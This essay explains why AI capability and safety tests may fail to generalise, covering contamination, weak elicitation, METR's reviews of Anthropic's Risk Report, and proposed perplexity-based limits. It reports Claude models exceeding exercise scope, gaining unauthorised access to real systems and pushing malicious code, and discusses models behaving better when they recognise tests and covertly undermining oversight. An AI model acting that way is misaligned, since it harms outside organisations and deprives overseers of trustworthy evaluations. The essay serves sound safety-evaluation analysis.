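Many leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out in advance what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. A framework typically names a harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and describes an ability that would make it much more likely. Testers choose tasks that a model with that ability should be able to do. If the model does well, the company adds safeguards, such as filters and tighter security, or delays the release. Otherwise, it releases the model with ordinary precautions. Nobody can safely test the harmful act itself, so the decision depends on how far the test results generalise.

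Suppose a company adds safeguards whenever a model succeeds at 50 or more of 100 test tasks. Model A has trained on the solutions to 40 of them. It succeeds at 95% of those and 30% of the others, so it scores

0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 30% = 56%.

Model B has seen none of the solutions. It has a 35% chance of success on each attempt at any task, and the testers allow one attempt. A user who can recognise a success and tries three times will get one with probability

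1 − 0.65³ = 73%,

if the attempts are independent.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average test score | 56% | 35% |
| Success rate in use | 30% | 73% |
| Company's decision | Extra safeguards | Ordinary precautions |

The company got both decisions backwards. Contamination made Model A look more capable than it was, and weak elicitation, meaning too little effort to draw out a model's best performance, made Model B look less capable than it was. Elicitation can matter even more than it did here, as GPT-5.6 Sol's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

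The belief that a model "only memorises" can make the second error worse. A manager who believes this may assume that Model B's 35 successes came from its training data and see no reason to pay for more testing. The company could check that assumption by changing the tasks and seeing whether Model B still succeeds, as researchers have done with school maths problems. The same belief has influenced publishers' AI policies, where it does less damage.

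A narrow test can mislead even if no answers have leaked. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) found that word overlap between a model's training data and a benchmark helped predict the model's score. Many standard benchmarks therefore differ only slightly from the training data. A model could pass such a test and still fail at a dangerous task that involves unfamiliar material.

Overrating a protective ability is much worse than overrating a dangerous one, which mostly wastes money and time. If Model A's job were to spot attempts to misuse other models, someone who saw only its score of 56% wouldn't know that it misses 70% of the attempts it hasn't seen before.

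How reassuring a low score is depends on how likely the testers were to find the ability if it existed. Let p be the probability, before testing, that a model has a dangerous ability, and s the chance that the tests would reveal it. If the tests find nothing and never raise false alarms, the probability falls to

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p).

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and tests would reveal that ability 80% of the time if the model had it. If the tests don't find it, the chance that the model has it falls to 4.8%. If the harm would cost a hundred times as much as the safeguards that prevent it, the company should add them whenever this chance is above 1%, so 4.8% is still too high to go without them. To bring it down to 1%, the tests would have to reveal the ability about 96% of the time.

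### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a detailed example of such reasoning. One chapter covers misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. In it, Anthropic considers whether a misaligned model with access to an organisation's systems could cause a catastrophe, for instance by sabotaging safety research, and judges the risk to be low. The company's previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists.

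In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also suggested to them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence.

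The review was fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, though it removed nothing.

METR's judgement depends on how far capability tests generalise. Nobody has tested whether a model can carry out a real catastrophe, so testers infer that it can't from failures at tasks that seem related. If the tests were too narrow or the elicitation too weak, the models could be in Model B's position. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning an ability to undermine oversight without anyone noticing. But it acknowledges that they may have more of this ability than it believes, and that relevant capabilities could change suddenly with scale. Much of the rest of the argument relies on that first claim, because a lack of observed misconduct is reassuring only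 if the model couldn't have hidden it.

A safety argument based on a model's limited capabilities also goes out of date faster than one based on good safeguards. Anthropic's report covered models up to mid-July 2026. 机器之心 reports that, on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, the company's June model Fable 5 scored 169.9, Fable 5.2 later scored 179.4, and an unreleased model scored 186.3 in November. METR's October judgement doesn't automatically apply to the newer models.

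Tests can also become too easy to support such an argument, because a test can help show that a model lacks an ability only if the model fails it. According to the blog post, Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether AI could automate research and development had saturated, meaning that models scored too highly for the tests to measure further progress.

METR reviewed the chapter on automated research separately, with much more access to Anthropic's private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

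An earlier review by METR (2026) shows that a conclusion can be right even if the evidence offered for it is poor. In February, Anthropic had argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low, relying partly on a small survey about how people used the model. METR found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on that evidence alone, but it agreed because its own tests, and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field, supported the same conclusion. The lack of reports is useful because it comes from real use, which tests can only imitate.

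### Whether good behaviour carries over

A model that can do something harmful may still never do it, so safety teams also test how it tends to behave. A model that solves a problem in a test can usually solve similar ones elsewhere, but its behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use, because it may recognise the test and behave differently.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real and in none of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises half of all tests, testers will see misbehaviour in 2.5% of tests. If a later version recognises 90%, they will see it in 0.5%. The later version will appear five times safer, although its behaviour in real use hasn't changed.

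The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking challenge in a simulated network, with the internet connected and the usual cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions that went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the true rate for that challenge was probably between 11% and 35%. This rate shouldn't be applied to ordinary use, which seldom involves hacking and has more safeguards. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

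A model's belief that it is in a test can also make its behaviour worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had set it up wrongly and the models could reach the real internet. A model that believed what it was told had some reason to think it couldn't harm anyone, so these cases are weak evidence of what the models would do if they knew the systems were real. They do strongly suggest that a mistake by the people in charge can produce a situation that no test covered.

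The four incidents seem to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of tests and training, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other cases as serious. But its first, smaller search had missed one of the four, and the larger search relied on a Claude model to recognise misconduct by other Claude models.

### A limit based on perplexity

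In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and doesn't depend on particular test tasks. He wants developers to agree on "common limits" that they won't cross until they have better ways to understand and monitor AI. Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how intelligent AI systems become, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

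For a text of N tokens, let P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) be the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Then

log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁),

and perplexity is e raised to this number. Log-perplexity is the same quantity as cross-entropy loss, which developers also call pretraining loss. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 50%, its log-perplexity is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, so it is as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options.

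*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76, and would be about 50% between 0.68 and 0.70.

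Perplexity on text kept out of training measures how well a model handles new items, and it covers every subject in that text. But it averages over all the tokens, most of which have little to do with any particular ability. Suppose a 1,000-token text contains one token that gives the answer to a hard problem. If a model's probability for that token rises from 1% to 90%, its log-perplexity on the text falls by only ln(90)/1000, or 0.0045, even though the model has gone from almost certain failure on the problem to likely success.

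Perplexity therefore gives little indication of which unfamiliar tasks a model can do. Pachocki admits he doesn't know what the next capabilities will be, and adds that current tests may not cover them. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which score (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple formula relates training budgets to accuracy on several popular benchmarks. But such a formula needs results from smaller models on the same task, so it can't predict success on a task that has no test.

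Companies also can't compare their published figures directly. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models give the same passage the same total probability, with a natural logarithm of −300. If one divides the passage into 300 tokens and the other into 400, their log-perplexities, which are averages per token, are 1.00 and 0.75. Averaging per character instead would remove the difference, though the companies would still have to use the same text. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for the difference was not hard.

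### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. 机器之心 explains these drawbacks in detail.

Pretraining loss doesn't measure improvements from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The capability scores below, from Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, show how much this matters for OpenAI's models.

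| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. This is a strong objection to a limit based on loss alone. But Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so the disagreement is partly about how much weight to give perplexity.

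In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among openly available reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as among the best open models overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. Ivanov considers it far from certain that this also holds for the leading companies' models, but if it does, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

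Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily distort the measure. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a company close to the limit could make training choices that worsen its loss but hardly affect the finished product. By contrast, to lower its score on a broad capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie. Davidmanheim agrees that a company could easily manipulate perplexity, but thinks most other measures would be even easier to distort.

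Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, which could be less safe. In Anthropic's automated tests, four recent models, ordered from smallest to largest, had misalignment scores of 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, where lower is better. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model, Fable 5.2, also showed the most awareness of being tested. Its better score could therefore have the same two explanations as the behaviour that Anthropic and AISI disagree about. Kaplan also accepts that models with lower loss can do more without written reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor, though the monitoring models may improve too.

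Perplexity avoids some errors that affect other tests. It doesn't saturate as easily as a benchmark, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so it could give them early warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Measuring it also requires no skill in prompting or choosing tools, so weak elicitation can't hide an improvement as it hid Model B's ability. Contamination can still lower perplexity if the training data includes the test text or something close to it. One METR staff member considers perplexity a much better basis for limits than computing power, because companies keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing.

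Mowshowitz also finds it useful, despite its flaws, for tracking one company's models over time. But it can't replace tests of the finished product. OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though the models became far more capable.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with broad capability scores, tests of whether models can escape monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before release. Companies would also wait a set number of days before using a new model for AI research, to give testers time to find abilities the first round of tests missed.
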